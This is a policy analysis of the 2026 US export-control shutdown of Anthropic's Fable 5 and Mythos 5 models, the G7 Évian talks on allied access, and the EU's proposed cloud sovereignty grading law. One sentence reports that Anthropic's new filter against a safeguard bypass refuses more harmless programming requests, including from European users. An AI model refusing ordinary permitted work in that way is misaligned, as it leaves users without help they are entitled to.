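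The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, then access does give away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests this argument against the rules for ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By that comparison, the possibility of distillation would not make access an export either.

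No court has ruled on whether the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that it had. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore claim the same authority again, and the next company to receive a letter will have to decide whether to comply before challenging it in court.

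### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have left the models open to foreigners living in the country. To exclude them, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check at short notice. Business customers made this harder because many reach a model through their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could cover foreign staff who used Fable 5 indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent.

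Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the rule concerned foreigners only because export law does. The US government had no equally quick way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require a largely foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not withdrawing products. No agency can recall an AI model the way regulators recall a dangerous drug. On this reading, officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used the one power they had ready.

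This explanation fits the earlier request for a voluntary withdrawal, which would have applied to Americans too. It also means the legal tool was poorly suited to its purpose, because the order covered a hospital's security team in Lyon but not an American criminal.

### The return of the models

On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

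Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. The list contained more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 again at an approved American bank but not at a French one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list at any time and that the controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

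The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its remaining American and international partners.

In the letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do: look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's own account is more specific. The company promised to:

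- give American officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test them before release;
- tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and share its replacements for them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government;
- work with other developers towards a common, voluntary security standard.

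Anthropic also added a filter against the reported bypass. It refuses more harmless programming requests than before, including those from European users. European governments gained no part in the new arrangements, since all the promises of early access and information were made to the United States.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an export control order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and limited them to a small group of "trusted partners", at the government's request. It had shown officials what the models could do and told them which partners would take part. (Around the Évian summit, leaders had discussed giving approved allies similar access to restricted models.)

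OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and "global partners", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI set the general release for Thursday 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

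A delayed release does less damage than a withdrawal, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But the GPT-5.6 case may be a better guide to what European customers can expect. It required no order that a company could challenge in court, and it followed the scheme Trump had set out on 2 June. Kessler later told Congress that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores that scheme, and that companies now know this. The June order describes the scheme as voluntary, but after the action against Anthropic, a developer would take a considerable risk by refusing to follow it.

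### Reactions in Europe and Canada

Canadian Prime Minister Carney was on his way to the G7 when the news broke. He told reporters in Ireland that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and said in a speech in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, said that Europe, Canada and others "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced models. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports both reactions and notes that Macron had long campaigned for digital sovereignty. His government had already begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service.

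French politicians across the political spectrum drew the same lesson. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for Mistral. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the shutdown further illustrated why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, but that its measures should not discriminate against partners. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the UK, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

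The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treated the shutdown as the arrival of the "kill switch", the remote suspension of a service, which Europeans had often warned about. The council usefully points out that running American services in French data centres would not remove the risk, because the American supplier would still control them. But it describes the measure as a suspension that deliberately targeted non-US users, and omits the Americans who lost access the same evening.

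### What happened to European users

There is little evidence that the cutoff caused harm in Europe. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5, but Nolan's report of the remark names none of them and describes no service that failed. Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to Birchall, and its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Many European companies must therefore have lost the model, but these figures don't show whether any of their services failed.

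The timing limited the damage, because Fable 5 had been on the market for three days and few organisations rebuild an essential system around a new model that quickly. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Companies whose software switched to the newest model automatically were most at risk, along with security teams that had begun using Mythos to look for flaws. If the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to withdraw all its models after a year of heavy use, customers would have needed to find another supplier or run an open-weight model themselves.

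The cut-off made executives aware of the risk even where it disrupted nothing. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously until that weekend. Warner also thought most executives would still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of organisations said they would do so.

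### What the episode proves

The shutdown is good evidence that an American official can end Europeans' access to a hosted model within hours. Lutnick needed no new law, court order or approval from other departments. Kessler confirmed that the usual review by the State, Defense and Energy departments does not apply to letters of this kind. Christakis notes that Washington neither consulted nor warned its allies. Any European contingency plan that depends on advance notice is therefore poor.

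The cutoff is weak evidence that Washington wants to use its control over access against Europe. Americans lost the models too, the stated concern was cybersecurity, and officials spoke from the start of restoring access. Christakis is right that, in the first two weeks, the cutoff was not a weapon aimed at Europe.

The partial return weakens that argument somewhat. Once the government could choose who got Mythos 5 back, it chose American organisations and left the international partners waiting. It had a practical reason, since American officials know American power companies and banks better than European ones. But the shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer with working identity checks could obey the next order by cutting off foreigners alone, which would leave European users more exposed than they were in June.

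Hugh Milward of Microsoft had expected commercial interest to protect allies from a cut-off. It didn't prevent the order, but it probably helped to end it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. This commercial pressure protects allies better against a ban of several months than against one of several days.

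### American rules since July

The Commerce Department does not appear to have used an export control order against a hosted model again. On 1 September, Anthropic released two upgraded models, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners only, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The department has not turned the June order into a general rule either, and its November rule on remote access concerns chips. McQue (2026) explains in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries although they could not buy them. Besides the licences for five countries such as Brazil, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing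 power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. European data centres with Chinese customers may need to check whether this provision covers them. European companies that rent computing power or use American models do not need a licence under it.

The November rule avoided the legal problem of June by attaching the licence to the chips, which do cross borders, rather than declaring remote use to be an export. The licence depends on who will use the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule formally deletes the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

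As written, American export rules now cover AI models less explicitly than they did in June. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but the department can still send a private letter to a single developer. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argued in July that the United States lacked both a standard process for assessing the security risks of such models and a set of proportionate remedies. Without them, a European customer has no published criteria for predicting which model Washington might restrict, and would probably learn of the next order from its supplier after the model had stopped working.

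## What the leaders and AI companies did at Évian

The G7 summit at Évian opened on 15 June 2026, three days after Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, and ran until 17 June. The wars in Iran and Ukraine took up most of the summit. The leaders discussed AI on the last day, at a working lunch with the heads of a dozen AI companies. America's allies wanted to regain access to the restricted models. They left with an agreement to keep talking and nine joint declarations, none of them on access to AI.

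### The working lunch

The official theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek's reprint of an Associated Press report, *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts only one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and business, a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, when France was also the host.

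Five of the companies were American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the business software company Salesforce. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it.) Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) names those five and six others, and the Associated Press adds Domyn. The seven from other countries were:

| Company | Country | Main products |
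| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | France | Open-weight language models |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses and governments |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Image generators |
| Domyn | Italy | Language models for banks and other regulated industries |
| Sakana AI | Japan | AI research, including systems that automate scientific work |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Videos with AI-generated presenters |
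| Sarvam AI | India | Models for Indian languages |

Every G7 country therefore had one of its own companies at the summit. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) argues that the hosts did this deliberately, because the other members see dependence on the United States as a liability. Bitter infers the motive from the guest list without citing a French statement. The inference is reasonable, since France would have had little reason to invite a maker of corporate videos if it had simply wanted the strongest developers.

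The smaller companies also had commercial interests. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Chan that he wanted to extend the company's partnerships from Canada and Germany to the whole G7, under a standard that "guarantees ownership of models, data, and local compute". At the lunch, he urged the democracies to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first. China currently holds one of those two places. But a French bank that had lost access to Mythos 5 the previous Friday probably couldn't have replaced it with anything the seven companies sold.

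### What each side asked for

Before the lunch, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" by the limits on foreign users. They were more careful in public. According to The National (2026), the Europeans planned to stay out of Trump's quarrel with Anthropic, which he had called a "radical left" company, and to lobby the United States to treat Europe as a trusted partner.

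Macron was the bluntest. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". His main argument was commercial. He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He said American AI companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch. He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down.

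The warning is somewhat persuasive because the Trump administration is trying to sell complete American AI systems to foreign governments, and any sensible buyer will ask what happens if US policy changes. It is less persuasive for Mythos 5, because buyers had no better model to switch to and the officials who restricted it were worried about hackers rather than sales.

Von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, were gentler. Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. She argued that both sides gain if Europeans can use the best models, because the American and European financial systems are connected. Merz hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the American government, and said that the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe had to catch up.

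Trump's aims are less clear. He sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and his officials committed to very little. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report in Arab News, quotes a White House official as saying that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

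Carney wanted secure access to AI too, and Canada responded favourably when Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Carney had warned two weeks earlier that AI could be weaponised against his country, but a coalition on rules would not oblige Canada to buy American models, and it might give Ottawa some influence over decisions that Washington now makes alone.

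### The trusted partner arrangement

The idea of a trusted partner arrangement, which would give approved allies access to restricted American models, attracted the most attention at Évian. Leaders discussed it mainly with Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. Almost everything known about its terms comes from anonymous officials and diplomats.

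One of them told Reuters that a trusted partner could be a country or a company. If Washington approved France as a country, the French government could presumably decide which hospitals and banks used the model, whereas American officials would decide if Washington approved companies one at a time.

The reports describe advanced systems from companies such as Anthropic but do not list the models. The stated purpose was to help allies build better cyber defences, so the obvious candidate was Mythos 5.

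Washington would decide which partners got access. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the arrangement as conditional access, in which partners accept American terms on how they use a model and who oversees that use. The article warns that this would rank allies, with some getting broad access and others little or none. This is an analyst's reading of an idea that nobody had put in writing, and the article goes too far in calling the arrangement a summit compromise. But it is hard to see how else the scheme could work while the Commerce Department has the legal power to restrict the models.

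The vaguest part is what the allies would give in return. Diplomats told The National that partners would "exchange innovations" so that China did not catch up with American and European technology. Von der Leyen offered Europe's "vibrant innovators ecosystem" and its growing market for industrial AI. The United States already has access to most of that, since American companies sell freely in Europe and can buy its start-ups.

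The leaders explored common principles on AI access but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) also describes the talks as exploratory, and reports that Macron led them and held separate meetings with the executives. Macron said afterwards that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks.

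The US Commerce Department partly released Mythos 5 in a letter of 26 June, but American companies got access first. The letter used the phrase "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported the same day that the approved companies were American. The same words had been used at Évian, but they now described a scheme that admitted no allied government.

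Around the same time, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that they signed while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models, and concludes that allies will be trusted partners only in some cases. Supply chain cooperation was one of the few things Europe could have traded for access, but there is no sign that it got any access in return.

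The arrangement became less urgent once everyone could use Fable 5 again. The dispute was now about a small class of models with strong hacking abilities. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) found in early July that Washington was still deciding which NATO allies could use them. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was also telling Anthropic and OpenAI which companies could have their new models.

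By October the administration had a framework for frontier models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The United States and its G7 allies do not appear to have published a trusted partner agreement by early December 2026. Some European organisations may have obtained restricted models through a developer's own vetting. Without a published agreement, they cannot know how long that access will last or what would end it.

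### The companies' proposal for common standards

The executives' own proposals were about rules. Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, and Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and wanted an international forum to set globally accepted standards for testing models and give impartial analysis of their abilities and risks.

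According to the Policy Center for the New South, Amodei and Hassabis favoured closer coordination among allies, easier access to the best models for those allies and tighter export controls on China, while Altman's approach was more open to the rest of the world. A standards body is also separate from the trusted partner arrangement, although Bitter treats them as one, because a European government could help write the tests for frontier models without having any right to use the models.

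Gomez said the lunch had produced several proposals and a consensus that "we need something". The companies have a commercial interest in common standards, because a different law in every market costs them money. Al Majalla adds that large developers can afford testing and audits more easily than small ones, so strict rules might protect OpenAI from competition by Mistral. That is a risk for Europe, whose developers are mostly small.

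Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the offer but change it so that governments and civil society help write the standards and companies have to obey them. It also recommends extending the standards beyond technical matters to how AI companies behave in the market. For example, companies might have to let other developers connect to their systems, give those developers access to computing power and submit to audits.

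Brookings points to two precedents. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and a country that ignores its standards can end up on a blacklist that makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. (Brookings says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. Central bankers had actually set it up in 1974, and it was the set of rules called Basel III that followed the crisis.)

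These examples support the demand for enforcement better than the demand for wider participation, because the members of both bodies are public authorities. They also worked because the United States wanted them to. Trump's order of 2 June had just ruled out a mandatory licence under its voluntary testing scheme, and his administration would have to change course before it enforced an international standard on American developers. The other six G7 members could make compliance a condition of selling to their own governments, which would give the standard some force without American help.

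Governments have moved slowly since the lunch. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) said that several democracies would spend the coming months building a platform to set common standards and share information on security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety.

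The G7's digital ministers then met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. The French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, describes in detail. The ministers discussed:

- the risk that models behave in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of human control;
- the use of models for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons;
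- measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release;
- a coordinated G7 approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

The leaders considered a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's existing work but did not decide to create one. They planned to rely on voluntary cooperation with developers and on existing bodies. One of these is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Developers use its reporting framework to publish accounts of how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. By October, 31 organisations had reported under the framework's second version, up from 19 under the first. The framework makes developers easier to compare, but it lacks the enforcement that Brookings thinks a standard needs.

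### What the leaders signed

Two of the nine declarations contain the main passages on AI. In one, the G7 *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors*, the leaders support sharing data and "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". The stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety", which is much narrower than a general agreement on how to test frontier models.

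The same declaration asks chatbot makers to turn on safety settings for children by default and to offer parental controls and age checks. Carney had two priorities, child safety and cloud standards, and got a declaration only on child safety.

The other text is the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Because of the rapid progress of frontier models, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group, made up of specialists from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks, to, "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices". The group is a sensible place to discuss whether hackers could use Mythos against a bank. But it has no authority over who may use the model, and "as appropriate"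 means its members can decide how much information to share.

The growth statement also comes closest to a promise on sovereignty. The leaders say they will look for weaknesses in strategic sectors, including critical technologies, "with a view to reducing excessive dependencies". A European official could quote that line to defend buying fewer American cloud services. But the paragraph containing it begins with complaints about "non-market policies and practices", the G7's usual phrase for Chinese subsidies and overcapacity, so the American negotiators surely read the line as being about China.

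Elsewhere in the statement, in a passage on energy, fertilisers and other commodities, the leaders call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The United States agreed to this passage on commodities five days after barring foreigners from two AI models.

### Was the summit a success?

Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that France built the agenda to keep Trump engaged. Macron moved the summit to avoid a clash with Trump's birthday celebrations. He also left out subjects, including broad governance of digital technology, on which the United States would not engage or would take a position the other six could not accept. As a result, according to Chatham House, the leaders did not address the need for stronger public guardrails on AI or many countries' wish for sovereignty over the digital products they use.

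The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto is more positive. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts 182 public commitments and calls the results strong. Bitter, writing for the same group, concedes that the share of commitments on digital matters fell from 47% at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, partly because leaders made so many commitments on other subjects. Bitter argues that better substance more than made up for the drop, and that members intend to pursue sovereignty and cooperation together.

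The declarations support Chatham House's account more than Bitter's. Bitter's main evidence of cooperation on AI is the passage on common standards for assessing models, but Bitter's quotation omits the words that limit it to children's safety. Bitter also relies on the request to the cyber expert group. Neither passage commits a government to testing, restricting or sharing a frontier model.

Chatham House's account explains the lunch less completely. Macron raised the question of access directly with Trump's government, in front of the companies concerned. An agenda built purely to avoid friction would hardly have brought Amodei and Trump together that week. The disagreement came up at the lunch but stayed out of the texts, which need every member's consent.

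Bitter is more convincing about what governments are doing at home. Macron asked for American models and promised money for French ones on the same afternoon, and von der Leyen requested access two weeks after proposing laws to reduce Europe's dependence. The two policies are compatible as long as European alternatives are weaker. The cooperation has also become somewhat more substantive since June, because the October statement covers loss of control and testing before release, which the Évian declarations do not. But it is a chair's statement, which binds governments even less than a leaders' declaration, and it is about the risks of frontier models rather than allies' access to them.

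Chatham House suggests that France could have been bolder by publishing additional declarations with the other five members and the guest countries, without asking the United States to sign. On AI, such a group could have promised to open public contracts to one another's companies, as Canada had proposed in its June strategy. But the group could not have restored anyone's access to Mythos 5. Only the US government could do that, and a public split might have annoyed it.

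## How the proposed EU law would grade cloud services by sovereignty

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) twelve days before the G7 summit opened. It would require public bodies in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of four grades, called Union assurance levels. The lowest level mainly requires the provider to keep data and equipment in the EU, while the highest bars any foreign government or company from controlling the provider or its software. American companies could still compete for most public-sector cloud work. None of the levels would have kept Anthropic's two models running in June.

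### The package and its money

The European Commission's package of 3 June contains two bills, CADA and the Chips Act 2.0, and two policy papers, the Open Source Strategy and a roadmap for using digital technology and AI in the energy system.

CADA has little money of its own. In the bill's financial statement, the European Commission describes it as mainly a legal framework that relies on other EU programmes for funding. Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, which fund research and digital projects, could support it at first. From 2028 it would depend largely on a new research programme and a European Competitiveness Fund, which was still a proposal in June.

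The sums that the statement does specify are small. The Commission would need 25 staff, 15 of them moved from other work. A joint purchasing service would cost about €6 million a year, which public authorities would cover through a fee of around 2% on what they buy. That implies joint purchases of roughly €300 million a year, about 0.1% of the €264 billion that the EU spends annually on mostly American IT. Public bodies could also share spare computing capacity through a platform called the EuroCloud Federation, for a membership fee that would start at about €75,000 a year and fall as more of them joined.

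The larger figures in the debate are not public funds. The €120 billion is the Commission's estimate of what the chip industry needs. For cloud and AI, the bill only encourages private investors to take the EU's goals into account when they plan their spending.

The Chips Act 2.0 would promote investment in advanced chips, make supply chains more resilient and bring European chipmakers together with the industries that buy from them. CADA is meant to help by creating demand for European chips. A data centre could earn special status partly by using processors "designed and/or manufactured in the Union", and bidders for public contracts could earn points for the same thing. Under this wording, a chip designed in Europe but made in Taiwan would count, so European chip designers could benefit years before any European plant makes AI chips in volume.

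CADA would also speed up the construction of data centres. Each member state where companies are adding capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. The authorities would issue one basic permit for the whole zone in advance, then have at most 12 months to decide on each project. The Commission could also select "strategic projects", which would qualify for public support if they met two of five criteria, such as helping to stabilise the electricity grid. None of the criteria concerns ownership, so Amazon could qualify as readily as a European company.

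### What each level requires

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). To qualify for a level, a service must also meet all the requirements of the levels below it.

- **Level 1.** The provider must be established in the EU and keep its equipment and its customers' data there, unless the public body asks for something else. Technical support can come from abroad if the provider can trace and control it. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them.
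- **Level 2.** Staff and technical support must be in the EU too, and the service needs a cybersecurity certificate. Foreign companies may not train their AI systems on data from the service. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner and its home government cannot read customer data, interrupt the service or make it enforce foreign sanctions.
- **Level 3.** No foreign government or company may control the provider or the subcontractors that help deliver the service, unless the Commission has approved the country concerned. Their staff must be EU citizens.
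- **Level 4.** The exception for approved countries disappears, and the service needs a cybersecurity certificate of the "high" grade. The provider must also show that no foreign company has effective control over the design, maintenance and future development of its software.

All four levels cover software and exclude hardware. A level 4 service could therefore run entirely on American chips.

Level 1 offers little protection against the CLOUD Act, the American law on access to data held by American companies. A provider that obeyed a warrant and sent a town's records to the United States would break the rule on keeping data in the EU, but Level 1 would not require it to prove beforehand that it could refuse such a warrant.

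Level 2 is the first to deal with a foreign government's powers. To meet its condition on sanctions, a provider would have to show that its American owner could not make it cut off a customer like Karim Khan, the prosecutor who lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him.

It is unclear whether an American company's subsidiary could prove this. Cloud companies sell special versions of their services to worried Europeans, but the European Commission writes in the bill that these "do not address the core sovereignty issues". The same companies can still reach level 2 if they take the right legal, technical and organisational measures.

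The guidance for auditors is stricter than the criteria. It tells them to ask a foreign-controlled provider for evidence that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request for data or an order to disrupt the service. The provider might meet the technical part, for instance by leaving the encryption keys with the customer. The legal part is harder for a subsidiary of an American company, because its parent must still obey American law.

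At level 2, the guidance also tells auditors to ask for proof that the Commission has approved the provider's home country. This looks like a drafting mistake, since approval is a condition only at level 3. If auditors took the instruction literally, American companies could not qualify for level 2. The annexes also refer to the wrong article for the approval procedure.

According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a law-firm analysis from June, the Commission assumes that about 70% of existing public-sector cloud work would need level 1, about 20% level 2 and about 1% level 4, which leaves slightly under 10% for level 3. American providers could compete for about 90% of the work if they can meet level 2, and about 70% if they can't.

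### The French model

The levels build on SecNumCloud, a French certificate for cloud services that handle sensitive data. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that since 2022 the scheme has required protection from foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act, and that French government projects with sensitive data must in practice use a certified service. EU officials tried to put similar conditions into a voluntary European cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, but removed them when member states could not agree. CADA would bring the conditions back in a binding law.

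The French experience also shows the limits of an ownership test. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs on Google's technology, and a similar French company, Bleu, runs on Microsoft's. According to Hogan Lovells, the French cybersecurity agency has acknowledged that a certificate does not remove this technological dependence.

According to Mondaq, joint ventures of this kind are the realistic way for an American company to take part at level 3. Such a venture would still have to pass a broad test of control, in which auditors would examine every shareholder with at least 5%, veto rights, loans, and very long-term supply contracts that give a supplier as much influence as an owner. A French company that could not operate without Google might fail on that last point. If it passed, it would still need a plan for moving to other software in case the United States imposed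 restrictions. Only level 4 requires software that no foreign company controls.

### Who certifies a service

At level 1, the provider assesses itself, publishes a statement that it complies and sends the evidence to a national authority for approval. Small and medium-sized companies don't need that approval. The system is cheap, but most public-sector cloud work would rest on the provider's own assessment.

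For the higher levels, the provider hires an independent auditor. The auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the previous year or audited it under this law in the previous ten years, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result. The provider sends the report to the authority in the country of its main establishment, which has 60 days to assess it. Authorities in the other member states have another 60 days to object. If the authorities cannot settle a dispute, the Commission decides. An auditor reviews the service every year, and the Commission lists all recognised services in a public register.

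Ireland would have an important role in this procedure because the largest American technology companies have their European bases there. Irish authorities would be judging companies that pay a substantial share of the country's corporation tax, according to Mondaq. The other member states' right to object is therefore a useful safeguard.

### How a public body learns which level it needs

National governments, not individual hospitals or town halls, would set the required levels. Under Article 29, each member state would have to assess which public activities help to preserve "public order", within a year of the law's entry into force and every two years after that. It would look at defence, policing, justice and border control, and at the sectors that EU cybersecurity law already treats as critical, such as energy, health, transport and water. For each activity it identified, the government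 would consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state obtained them or the service stopped. It would then assign the activity level 2, 3 or 4, while all other activities would need level 1.

Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, warns that member states could reach very different conclusions about the same activity. France, with its SecNumCloud rules, might require level 3 for patient records while Ireland accepted level 2. The Commission would supply a common method and could impose a level if it found a government's choice inadequate. That power might reduce the differences, but some governments are likely to resist letting the Commission decide how they protect their police computers.

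A public body that needed a new provider would have at most 12 months to move. It could depart from the rules in exceptional cases: if no recognised service could do the job, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The cost exemption could become a large loophole, because the bill does not define "disproportionate".

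### The exception for approved countries

The Commission could allow providers from a particular country to apply for level 3. Article 18 sets six conditions:

- The EU has formally recognised the country's protection of personal data as adequate.
- The country has no power over its cloud companies that would conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It cannot make them degrade or interrupt a service, or enforce sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
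- It has no measures that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies and services".
- Its market is open to European cloud services.
- European providers get equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would fail several of these tests. The CLOUD Act conflicts with the condition on access to data, and American sanctions law conflicts with the one on enforcing sanctions. The order against Anthropic is an example of a government impeding the supply of state-of-the-art technology, although the condition on supply concerns services from the cloud provider itself. According to Mondaq, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, conceded that American companies would find it very difficult to reach the two highest levels while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

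The European Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which suggests that it sees them as candidates. The conditions are demanding even for friendly countries. Most governments can order their own companies to apply sanctions, so the Commission would have to compare a country's sanctions with the EU's, and do so again whenever either side changed its list.

### A hospital that uses an American model

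Suppose a public hospital in Lyon wants a cloud service that summarises patient records with an American AI model. Health care is one of the critical sectors, so the French government might assign this use to level 2 or 3, while a tool for planning staff canteen menus would probably stay at level 1. The hospital has offers from an American hyperscaler, its EU subsidiary and a provider with European owners.

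| Level | American parent company | Its EU subsidiary | EU-owned provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No, if it is not established in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Only if it can show that its parent and the US government cannot interfere | Yes, if its staff and support are in the EU |
| 3 | No | No, unless the Commission approves the United States | Yes, if its staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | No | No | Only if no foreign company controls its software |

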